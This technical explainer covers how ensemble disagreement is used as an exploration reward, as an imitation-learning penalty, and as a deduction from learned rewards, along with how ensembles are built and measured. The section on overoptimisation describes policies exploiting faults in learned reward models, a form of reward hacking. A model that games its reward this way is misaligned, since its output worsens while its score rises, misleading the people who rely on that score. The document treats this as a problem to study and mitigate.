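# Ensemble disagreement in exploration and imitation learning: as a reward, as an estimate of expert support, and as a penalty on learned rewards

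## What disagreement among trained models says, and three things done with it

An ensemble is a group of models, called members, trained for the same task with different starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), different samples of the data, or both. Their disagreement is a number for how far apart their predictions are on the same input, usually the variance. Members tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and differ on other inputs, so disagreement is a rough measure of how well the training data covers an input. Much of its appeal is that it can be computed without knowing the right answer.

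Researchers use disagreement among models in three ways when they train agents. They reward an agent for disagreement to encourage exploration, penalize an agent for it when the agent is imitating an expert, and subtract it from a learned reward whose errors a policy could otherwise exploit.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts, by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in a state, a description of its situation that ideally contains everything needed to predict what comes next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. For a robot arm that has to put a cube in a box, the state could be the joint angles and the cube's position, and the action could be a command to the motors. The reward could be 1 when the cube lands in the box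 and 0 at every other step. Often the agent gets only an observation, such as a camera image, and has to infer the state from it.

A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run. Many methods also use a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write it in *World Models* as a learned transition function, $\hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at time $t$.

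For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. One alternative is to show the agent demonstrations by an expert. The simplest way to learn from them is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the expert's action in each demonstrated state. Another alternative is to train a reward model, usually on human judgements of which of two behaviours is better, and use its score as the reward.

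### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty). Collecting more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they can look up the word (it means head) and have no comparable way to learn how the coin will land.

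Ensembles can in principle tell these apart. Suppose five models learn to predict the payoff of a fair coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. After a few tosses, a model whose sample happened to contain many heads might predict 0.7 and another 0.4. After ten thousand tosses, all five predict about 0.5. Each is still wrong by about a half on every toss, so the prediction error (the distance between a model's prediction and the outcome) stays high, while the disagreement has almost vanished. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) rely on this argument in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* when they reward agents for disagreement.

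The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the apparent randomness came partly from a missing measurement. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) documents that researchers use the two terms to mean different things.

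A more consequential complaint is that the phrase "would shrink with more data" is unclear about where the extra data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at 0, where the labels are coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label at 1. A million more labels at 0 would leave the label at 1 just as uncertain, while a single label at 1 would settle it. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data removes from uncertainty that only data from somewhere else removes. An exploring agent can collect data from somewhere else, but an imitator with a fixed set of demonstrations can't, so it can use disagreement only as a warning.

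### The origin in active learning

The idea of acting on disagreement comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, because labels are expensive. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of "students" on the same labelled examples, then asking the teacher to label an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative. The committee trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

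The simplest case is the high-low game. A teacher picks a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses numbers and is told whether each is too high or too low. The answers narrow the secret to an interval. Once that interval is short, a random guess will usually fall outside it, so the learner already knows the answer. After ten random guesses, the interval is about 1/6 long on average, compared with 1/1024 after ten guesses that each cut it in half. Each halving guess yields one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry.

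The midpoint is easy to find in this game, but for most models nobody can compute the set of all weight settings that fit the data, let alone find a question that splits it evenly. The committee stands in for that set. If its members are drawn at random from the set, an input that divides them evenly probably divides the whole set fairly evenly too, and this becomes more reliable as the committee grows. For the high-low game and for a perceptron (a one-layer network), Seung and colleagues found that the information gained per question levels off above zero, so error falls exponentially with the number of questions, whereas with random questions it falls only as an inverse power. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that error also falls exponentially with a two-member committee whenever its information gain stays above some positive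 value.

These results require conditions that later applications do not meet: the teacher's answers contain no noise, some student can represent the true rule exactly, and the committee members are drawn at random from all the students that fit the answers. A few neural networks trained in the ordinary way are not such a random sample. The method also slows down as the committee improves, because it relies on random inputs to provoke disagreement, and the wait for one that does grows in inverse proportion to the remaining error. An agent in an environment has a harder problem, since it cannot request an arbitrary state and has to find actions that lead there. Pathak and colleagues, who were inspired by Query by Committee, train a policy to seek out states where the models disagree.

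### The two assumptions

Every use of ensemble disagreement rests on two assumptions: members agree where data are dense, and they disagree where data are absent.

Ensemble members agree near the training data because training pulls them all towards the same targets, and many nearby examples leave little room to differ. The expectation that they disagree away from the data has weaker support, because ordinary training does not push them apart anywhere. They differ there only because training leaves their predictions unconstrained, so the effects of different starting weights and different samples persist.

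A small example shows both. Take two data points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and curves of the form

$$y = x + c\,x(x-1).$$

Every value of $c$ fits both points exactly, because the last term is zero at $x=0$ and at $x=1$. Let three members have $c = -1$, $0$ and $1$. At $x = 0.5$ they predict 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Their predictions move further apart beyond the two points, to −3, 3 and 9 at $x = 3$ and to −80, 10 and 100 at $x = 10$.

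Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, ran the neural-network version with 20 noisy points around the curve $y = x^3$. Combining several networks improved the uncertainty estimate, especially far from the points. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) repeated the experiment with 20 points placed only between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4, and the ensemble's uncertainty again grew with distance from them. In some places it grew too little, and the true curve fell outside the ensemble's confidence band but stayed inside those of two rival methods.

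The toy curves also show how the second assumption can fail. Suppose the members may only be straight lines, so that $c$ is always 0. Exactly one line passes through the two points, so every member finds it and they all agree at $x = 10$, whether or not the truth is a straight line. If it isn't, this is false agreement, which means that members give the same wrong prediction on an input their data did not cover. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example for classifiers, in which all the linear boundaries that fit the data classify a new point the same way, but allowing quadratic boundaries produces disagreement. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on how flexible the models are as well as on the data.

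The disagreement also depends on the starting weights. In the example, training never changes $c$, because $c$ has no effect at either data point, so each member keeps its starting value. Doubling the spread of starting values doubles the width of the fan, even though the data are the same. Young proves the general version for linear models with more parameters than data points. The variance of the members' predictions equals the variance of their starting weights times a factor measuring how much of the input the data leave undetermined. That factor is zero for the training inputs and positive elsewhere, so this kind of disagreement appears where the data don't determine the prediction, but its size is close to arbitrary.

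Young also describes how disagreement can disappear when networks are trained across many datasets, because they can all converge on the same hedged prediction. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell during training from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a unit of information), while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. An ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to the linear case than to this one. Even so, the second assumption is best treated as a tendency that has to be checked in each application. *Position* (2026) points to several experiments in which measures of aleatoric uncertainty identified unfamiliar inputs better than measures of epistemic uncertainty did, the reverse of what most people in the field expect.

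### Three uses and the problems they address

| Use | What the ensemble contains | Disagreement is | New data for the ensemble during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Dynamics models | Sought, as a reward | Yes, from wherever the agent goes |
| Imitation | Cloned policies | Avoided, as a cost | No; the agent keeps acting, but the demonstrations are fixed |
| Learned rewards | Reward models | Avoided, as a deduction from the reward | Usually no; the human preferences are fixed |

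**Sparse rewards.** A reward is sparse when the agent rarely receives it. If success takes ten correct choices in a row with four options each time, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, every policy it tries scores zero, so training has no signal for improving the policy. One response is to use an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own models at every step. Disagreement among dynamics models can serve as this reward. It is high in places the agent has seldom visited, and it falls once the agent has gone there and the models have trained on the new data, so the agent has a reason to move on. Without this retraining, the agent would keep being rewarded for visiting the same places.

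**Covariate shift.** Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states an expert visited, but the policy then has to act in the states it reaches itself. Covariate shift is the difference between the two. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot's slightly misaligned grasp produces observations that no demonstration contained. The policy is less accurate there, so it errs again and drifts further outside the expert's support, the set of states (or state-action pairs) that the expert visits with non-zero probability. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) quotes Pomerleau, who trained a network to steer from camera images in 1989 and remarked that it must also learn "how to recover once a mistake has been made".

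If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps on the expert's states and never recovers, a mistake at step $t$ spoils the remaining $T - t$ steps, and the expected number of bad steps is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers at once. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the same quadratic worst case for language models that act over many turns.

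Asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches works well, but the expert must remain available. Penalizing disagreement among cloned policies requires only the original demonstrations. The policies should agree in states the demonstrations cover and disagree elsewhere, so the penalty pushes the agent back towards states where imitation works. Because no new demonstrations are added, the penalty outside those states does not shrink as the agent practises.

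**Overoptimisation** means training a policy against a reward model past the point where the policy's behaviour starts to get worse. The true reward typically rises with the learned one at first, then falls while the learned one keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, expect a reward model trained on few human comparisons to be more prone to overoptimisation than one trained on many.

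Selecting by a noisy score always involves some loss, because it partly favors errors that happen to raise the score. But Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would keep rising, though more slowly than the learned one. The true reward falls only if the errors are of another kind, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) locates in outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

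Those are also the outputs on which several reward models should disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) justifies a penalty on the grounds that if one member of the ensemble scores a response highly and the others do not, the policy has probably found a fault in that member. Lowering the reward in such cases is a form of pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate of value wherever the estimate is uncertain. The penalty does not protect against a fault that all the members share.

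## Training the ensemble and computing its disagreement

Disagreement within an ensemble is informative only if the members could have learned different things from the same data, so the first decision in building one is how to make them differ.

### Making the members differ

The simplest way to make the members differ is to start each one from its own random weights. Each member then trains in the usual way on all the data, in its own random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues built their ensembles this way. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the method became the de facto standard in deep learning because of its results on independent benchmarks, though its lead narrows once the individual members' confidence matches how often they are right.

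Different starting weights produce no disagreement if training always ends at the same weights. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of linear regression, where all the members normally reach the same best fit, like the straight lines through two points in the earlier example. Young's linear models kept the spread of their starting weights only because many weight settings fitted the data equally well. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would leave one best setting and remove the spread.

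Training can lead neural networks to many different solutions, so the members of an ensemble usually differ, but sometimes only slightly. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), independently trained graph networks, which process data such as molecules, barely disagreed. Averaging them still improved predictions a little, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the lack of disagreement.

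The bootstrap trains each member on $n$ examples drawn with replacement from the $n$ available, which leaves out about 37% of them. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019) justify this in *Model-Based Active Exploration* on the grounds that members trained on different samples will probably make the same generalisation where the data support it, but can diverge where the data don't.

The drawback is that each member learns from less data. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested ensembles of ten on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that giving each member a random half of the images made predictions worse. They then mislabelled a quarter of the images in five of the classes, so that some inputs were noisier than others. There, training each member on 75% or 90% of the images gave a clear improvement. This makes sense because leaving out examples changes a member's predictions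 most where the labels are noisy, which is also where more data is needed to reach the same certainty.

The bootstrap can't create differences that the data don't contain. If an agent has never received a reward, every resample of its experience consists of zeros, and all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by adding to each member a second network with random weights that training never changes:

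$$\hat{y}_k(x) = f_{\theta_k}(x) + \beta\, p_k(x).$$

Here $f_{\theta_k}$ is the trainable network of member $k$, $p_k$ is its fixed random network (the prior function), and $\beta$ sets the prior's strength. Training adjusts $f_{\theta_k}$ so that the sum fits the data. If the target at an input is 0 and the prior term is 0.8, the trainable network learns to output −0.8. Far from the data, training does not make it cancel the prior, so the members still differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, also adding noise to the targets makes each member an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data.

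Osband and colleagues tested this on a grid of $N$ rows in which one of the $2^N$ action sequences earns a reward and each step towards it carries a small penalty. Their ensembles had 20 members, each estimating future reward, and the agent followed one member's estimates per episode. Only the bootstrap with prior functions succeeded on large grids, up to $N = 60$, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. The bootstrap alone failed on large grids, as did a version that pulled each member's weights back towards their random starting values.

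Prior functions add an untrained network to run for each member and a strength $\beta$ to tune. Their benefit can also be missed when predictions are scored one input at a time. On synthetic classification problems, Dwaracherla and colleagues could not distinguish any of their ensembles from a single network by that measure. The benefit appeared in joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once and so test whether the ensemble captures how its errors on one input relate to its errors on another. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) also reports that prior functions were crucial for joint predictions. Adding the bootstrap changed little when $\beta$ was tuned separately for each problem, but the combination did best when one setting was used for all problems. This favors using both for an agent that must explore from scratch, because nobody can tune $\beta$ for it in advance.

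Dropout avoids training several networks. It switches off a random subset of units on each pass through one network, and the spread of the outputs over repeated passes is used as the measure of disagreement. Its weakness is that the user, not the data, sets the amount of randomness. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating every training example leaves the spread unchanged. They call the result somewhat contrived, but an exploring agent needs the spread to shrink with more data, because its reward for visiting a place has to fall as data about that place accumulate.

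In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained with a robot world model and cut off its predicted trajectories when uncertainty passed a threshold. When they used dropout to estimate uncertainty, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 raised the threshold from the same calibration rule from 0.083 to 0.385, and trajectory length clearly adapted only at 0.8. They preferred an ensemble of five to dropout.

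Members can also differ by design. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built ensembles whose members predict a distribution of future reward but represent it differently, so they generalise differently. Small ensembles of this kind explored hard environments better than larger ensembles of identically designed members.

### Sharing an encoder

Training each ensemble member as a separate network takes more computation and storage. In engineering simulation, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) counts $K$ training runs, $K$ stored networks and $K$ evaluations per case for $K$ members. For game-playing agents, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared a disagreement ensemble of 26.47 million trained parameters with a single dynamics model of 2.65 million in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement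 Learning*. The ensemble was this large even though its encoder, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, was random and left untrained.

Many researchers train one encoder for the whole ensemble and give each member only a small network, or head, on top. Osband and colleagues did this to save computation on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Zymla and colleagues used five heads on a shared recurrent network in their experiments.

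If the shared encoder maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, each head makes the same prediction for both, so the heads agree as closely on the unfamiliar input as on the familiar one. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examines this risk in world models with frozen features, using an ensemble of three bootstrapped predictors. Sharing more of the network makes the problem worse. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, gave low epistemic uncertainty and behaved much like a single network.

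Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that heads on a shared body are statistically independent when the network is infinitely wide. This gives some theoretical support for sharing layers, but the condition rarely holds. In that limit, the shared layers also don't learn features, and learning features is the main reason to train an encoder.

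One way to keep the heads different is to penalize each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026) does this with heads trained on features from a pretrained language model. Osband and colleagues found that a similar penalty did little for whole networks on their grid task, but heads are much smaller, so the two results may not conflict. Such a penalty cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded.

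### From predictions to a number

When members predict numbers, the usual measure is the variance of their predicted means. For $N$ members and a state with $D$ dimensions it is

$$d(s,a) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mu_{ij}(s,a) - \bar\mu_j(s,a)\right)^2,$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is member $i$'s prediction for dimension $j$ and $\bar\mu_j$ is the average over members.

Suppose five models predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 for a single quantity. Their mean is 1.0, the squared distances from it add up to 0.02, and the variance is 0.004. Another five models predict 0.2, 1.5, 0.8, −0.3 and 1.1. Their mean is 0.66, the squared distances add up to 2.05, and the variance is 0.41, about a hundred times larger. Some implementations divide by $N-1$ instead of $N$, which gives 0.005 and 0.51. The ranking of the two ensembles stays the same, but a threshold set under one convention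 is wrong under the other.

Members often predict a variance $\sigma_i^2$ as well as a mean, to represent randomness in the environment. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Only the epistemic part is disagreement. An agent rewarded for the total would be drawn to noise.

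When members predict probabilities over a set of outcomes, the corresponding measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(P_i).$$

Entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a prediction is, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If two models both predict a fair coin, their average is also a fair coin, and the divergence is 1 − 1 = 0. If one model is certain of heads and the other of tails, the average is still a fair coin, but each model's entropy is zero, so the divergence is one bit. If the models give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 bits. The divergence can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits. Shyam and colleagues show that it equals the information an agent expects to gain by trying the action.

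For continuous states, members usually predict Gaussian distributions, and the entropy of an average of Gaussians has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues therefore switch to a different entropy, the quadratic Rényi entropy $H_2(p) = -\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx$, which does have one. The result is the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{e^{-\frac12 \Delta_{ij}^\top \Omega_{ij}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}}}{\sqrt{|\Omega_{ij}|}}\right] - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \ln|\Sigma_i| - \frac{D}{2}\ln 2,$$

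where $\Delta_{ij} = \mu_j - \mu_i$ is the gap between two members' means, $\Sigma_i$ is member $i$'s predicted covariance, and $\Omega_{ij} = \Sigma_i + \Sigma_j$.

With two members, one dimension and equal predicted variances $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{JRD} = -\ln\frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

It is zero when the means coincide and levels off at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when the gap between them is large relative to $\sigma$. A gap of 0.1 gives about 0.001 if both members predict a standard deviation of 1, and 0.69 if both predict 0.01.

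This sensitivity is useful in a noisy environment, but in a nearly deterministic one it could lead an agent to waste effort on tiny differences between confident predictions. Shyam and colleagues therefore replace each predicted variance with a blend weighted 10% to the prediction and 90% to a fixed upper bound. In their test with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the agent explored faster using the divergence than using the variance of sampled trajectories.

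### How many members

The variance across a few members is a noisy estimate of the variance across a very large ensemble. Zanger, Wu and colleagues show that, in the infinite-width limit, this estimate follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, so its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$. That is 100% for three members, 71% for five, 37% for 16 and 25% for 33. With five members, about one ensemble in ten would give less than 0.18 times or more than 2.4 times the true variance at a given input. Averaging over many output dimensions reduces the noise if their errors are not all alike. Averaging over neighbouring inputs helps less, because the same few members supply all the predictions.

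Even so, most of the measured benefit arrives early. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) varied the number of members on a text dataset, scoring the epistemic uncertainty by a correlation:

| Members | Correlation | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 3 | 0.189 | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 5 | 0.287 | 1.8× | 1.4× |
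| 10 | 0.298 | 2.8× | 2.0× |
| 20 | 0.318 | 4.8× | 3.6× |

Increasing the ensemble from one member to five raised the correlation by 0.235, and increasing it from five to twenty raised it by another 0.031. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), four models generally estimated epistemic uncertainty on multiple-choice questions as well as ten did.

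Reinforcement learning tends to need larger ensembles. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses actions using the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions, which predict future reward. Two value functions were too few, and the gains levelled off at about ten. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) tried 2 to 30 value functions and also settled on ten, although the number hardly mattered on one robot task.

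In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration*, Bucher, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2020) compared their own method with the Jensen-Rényi ensemble method of Shyam and colleagues on the maze task. Their own method replaces disagreement with a discriminator, a network trained to tell real trajectories from predicted ones, and sends the agent where the predictions look least realistic. The ensemble method covered more of the maze when it had 16 or more members. With fewer, it covered less of it than the discriminator method, and the gap widened as the ensemble shrank.

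This result comes from one environment with five runs per setting, in a paper that proposes a rival method, so it does not establish 16 as a general minimum. Exploration may still need more members than classification, because a classifier's uncertainty only has to rank the inputs it is given, whereas an exploring policy searches for the inputs with the highest disagreement and so tends to find those where noise makes the estimate too high. The extra compute is also hard to avoid at scale. Bucher and colleagues note that many vision models need a whole GPU to train, so an ensemble of 16 would need 16 GPUs.

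Training each member less reduces computation but changes what the ensemble measures. The three predictors in *Nothing to Disagree About* were trained with about 21% as many episodes and 5% as many optimiser steps as the original model. Their error on held-out data was more than twice the original's, and the ratio varied with how far ahead they predicted. Disagreement among such members may not reflect the uncertainty of the model the agent uses.

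### Estimating the variance with one network

Random network distillation is the best-known low-compute substitute for an ensemble. It trains a predictor network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the inputs seen so far, and treats the remaining error as a sign of novelty. Researchers used it for years without a clear account of what this error measures, but Zanger, Wu and colleagues show that it measures ensemble variance in the limit of infinitely wide networks.

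Subtracting one ensemble member from another trained on the same labels cancels the labels and leaves the difference between two random functions. Training shrinks this difference at the data and leaves it partly intact elsewhere. The distillation error is also a difference between two random functions, and training shrinks it according to the same equation. Half the mean squared error of a distillation network with $K$ outputs therefore has the same distribution as the variance of $K+1$ ensemble members. Because the labels cancel, disagreement in this limit depends only on which inputs the data contain, not on how hard their labels are to learn.

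In a small experiment with two-layer networks and ten training points, the gap between the two quantities fell steeply as the networks grew wider. How closely they match in ordinary networks, which do learn features, is still an open question.

Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, estimate the variance of an infinite ensemble more directly. For wide networks with suitable starting functions it has a formula:

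$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \Theta(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are by how much a training step on one changes the prediction for the other. The vector $k_x$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training input, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the training inputs. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Computing the second term directly requires inverting $K$, which is impractical for large datasets because $K$ has one row per training example.

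A network trained to output each training input's similarity to $x$ would predict the same term at $x$. So the method trains a single network that takes an input and a reference point and predicts their similarity. At test time, the new input $x$ serves as both, and subtracting the network's output from $\Theta(x,x)$ gives the variance.

The authors trained classifiers on one of four image datasets and checked whether uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one:

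| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 85.7% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3% |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0% |
| Random network distillation | 94.4% |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 96.6% |

The method was also the only one to reach the goal in every run of three sparse-reward maze tasks in the video game Doom. The baselines included random network distillation and an ensemble of value functions with priors, but no ensemble of dynamics models. These are good results given the method's approximations. It computes similarities from the last layer only, and its theory assumes a fixed dataset, while an exploring agent's data keep changing. For a builder who can't train and run ten members, either kind of distillation looks like a better choice than dropout or an ensemble of three.

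### Putting the number on a scale

Disagreement measured as variance has the squared units of the prediction, so a value such as 0.41 can't be interpreted without knowing those units. Recording a position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance by a million. When a state mixes positions, angles and speeds, the dimension with the largest numbers dominates the average. Zymla and colleagues prevent this by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data.

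Reward models need a further correction because human comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score has no effect on training. If one member scores two responses 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, they agree on the difference, but their raw scores are 10 apart. *RewardUQ* removes these offsets before computing the standard deviation.

An exploration reward must also stay usable as it shrinks during training. Bai and colleagues divide intrinsic rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards' discounted sum. This keeps the rewards at a steady size, but it also magnifies any remaining noise late in training, when little is left to discover.

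A better way to judge whether an input is unfamiliar is to compare the ensemble's disagreement on it with the disagreement on familiar data. One can compute the disagreement on every training example, take a high quantile such as the 98th percentile, and treat any input whose disagreement exceeds it as unfamiliar. The clipped cost used in imitation learning works this way. Held-out examples give a fairer quantile, because training reduces the members' disagreement on the examples they saw.

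A disagreement threshold set for one task does not carry over to another. Zymla and colleagues set the threshold from the typical disagreement at the end of a warm-up phase, and the same rule gave 0.081 for one simulated robot and 0.133 for another. The threshold may also need to change within a task. An imitator with fixed demonstrations can compute its quantile once, but an exploring agent has to recompute it as its data grow.

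## Rewarding an agent for reaching states where its dynamics models disagree

The standard algorithm for exploring by disagreement is the one by Pathak and colleagues, which can run without any reward from the task.

### The algorithm

The agent has one policy, five dynamics models with different starting weights, and an encoder $\phi$. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the agent records each observation $x_t$, action $a_t$ and next observation $x_{t+1}$. This record is called a rollout.
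2. Each model trains on its own bootstrap sample of the recorded steps, learning to predict $\phi(x_{t+1})$ from $\phi(x_t)$ and $a_t$.
3. The agent computes a reward $r_t$ for each step, equal to the variance of the five predictions.
4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

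PPO maximises the discounted sum of future rewards, so the agent can learn to pass through familiar states, where it gets almost no reward, to reach states where the models disagree.

The models predict features rather than raw pixels because earlier work had found that feature predictions generalise better. Pathak and colleagues extracted the features with a random, untrained encoder for video games and navigation, and with an image classifier trained on photographs for a real robot.

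The reward has to be the variance of the models' predictions, not of their errors. If the true value is 0 and two models predict 1 and −1, both are wrong by 1, so their errors have no variance even though their predictions differ. Pathak and colleagues tried the variance of the errors as a reward on Atari video games, and it did significantly worse.

### Differentiating the reward

The reward $r_t$ depends on the current observation and the action but not on the next observation. The agent can therefore compute the reward for an action before taking it, and how that reward would change if the action changed slightly.

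Suppose two models predict that a push of strength $a$ moves an object by $1.0a$ and $1.4a$. The reward is the variance of their predictions, $0.04a^2$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is $0.08a$. At $a = 0.5$ the reward is 0.01 and the slope is 0.04, so a harder push would produce more disagreement. Backpropagation carries this slope through the models to the action and then to the policy's weights, as in supervised learning.

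Prediction error doesn't allow this. The first model's error is $(x_{t+1} - 1.0a)^2$, and its slope with respect to $a$ depends on how the real outcome $x_{t+1}$ changes with $a$, which the agent doesn't know. The agent therefore has to try many actions and reinforce those that got more reward. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this type, gives very noisy estimates of the slope and so needs many trials.

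Pathak and colleagues tested direct differentiation on a Sawyer robot arm with a table of objects in front of it. An action consisted of a point on a 224 × 224 grid, one of 16 angles, and a choice between pushing and grasping, about 1.6 million possibilities in all. The robot trained with 20 objects, three at a time, and learned to interact with them in fewer than 1,000 attempts. The researchers then took the policies as they stood after 700 interactions and had each perform 80 actions on ten objects it had never seen:

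| Policy | Actions that touched an object |
|---|---|
| Disagreement, direct gradients | 67% |
| Random | 17% |
| Prediction error, REINFORCE | 1% |

The two trained policies differ in both reward and training algorithm, so we cannot attribute the gap between 67% and 1% to disagreement alone. In a simulated version of the task that kept the disagreement reward and changed only the algorithm, policies trained with direct gradients learned to touch the object about ten times faster than those trained with REINFORCE. Much of the gap on the real robot may therefore come from the direct gradients. This is still an advantage of disagreement, because prediction error cannot provide those gradients.

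The main limit on differentiating the reward directly is the horizon. Touching an object takes one action, but differentiating a reward many steps ahead requires feeding the models' predictions back into them, and the errors build up. Pathak and colleagues demonstrated only short horizons. For the driving game Enduro, they combined direct gradients with PPO, which handled the longer-term effects, and the agent learned faster than with PPO alone. Plan2Explore and MAX, the method of Shyam and colleagues, look further ahead by planning inside the learned model.

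### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error goes where its model is wrong, which helps it explore as long as the error comes from inexperience. If a maze contains a television showing random images, no model can predict the next image, so the error never goes away and the agent can collect reward indefinitely by watching. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. It is worst when the agent can change the channel with a remote control, because it can then produce the randomness at any time.

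Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, explain the trap by splitting the expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. Bias is the difference between the true average outcome and the average prediction over all the datasets the agent might have collected. Variance is how much the prediction would change from one such dataset to another. A reward for prediction error includes all three, whereas ensemble disagreement estimates only the variance, which is the only one that reliably falls with more data.

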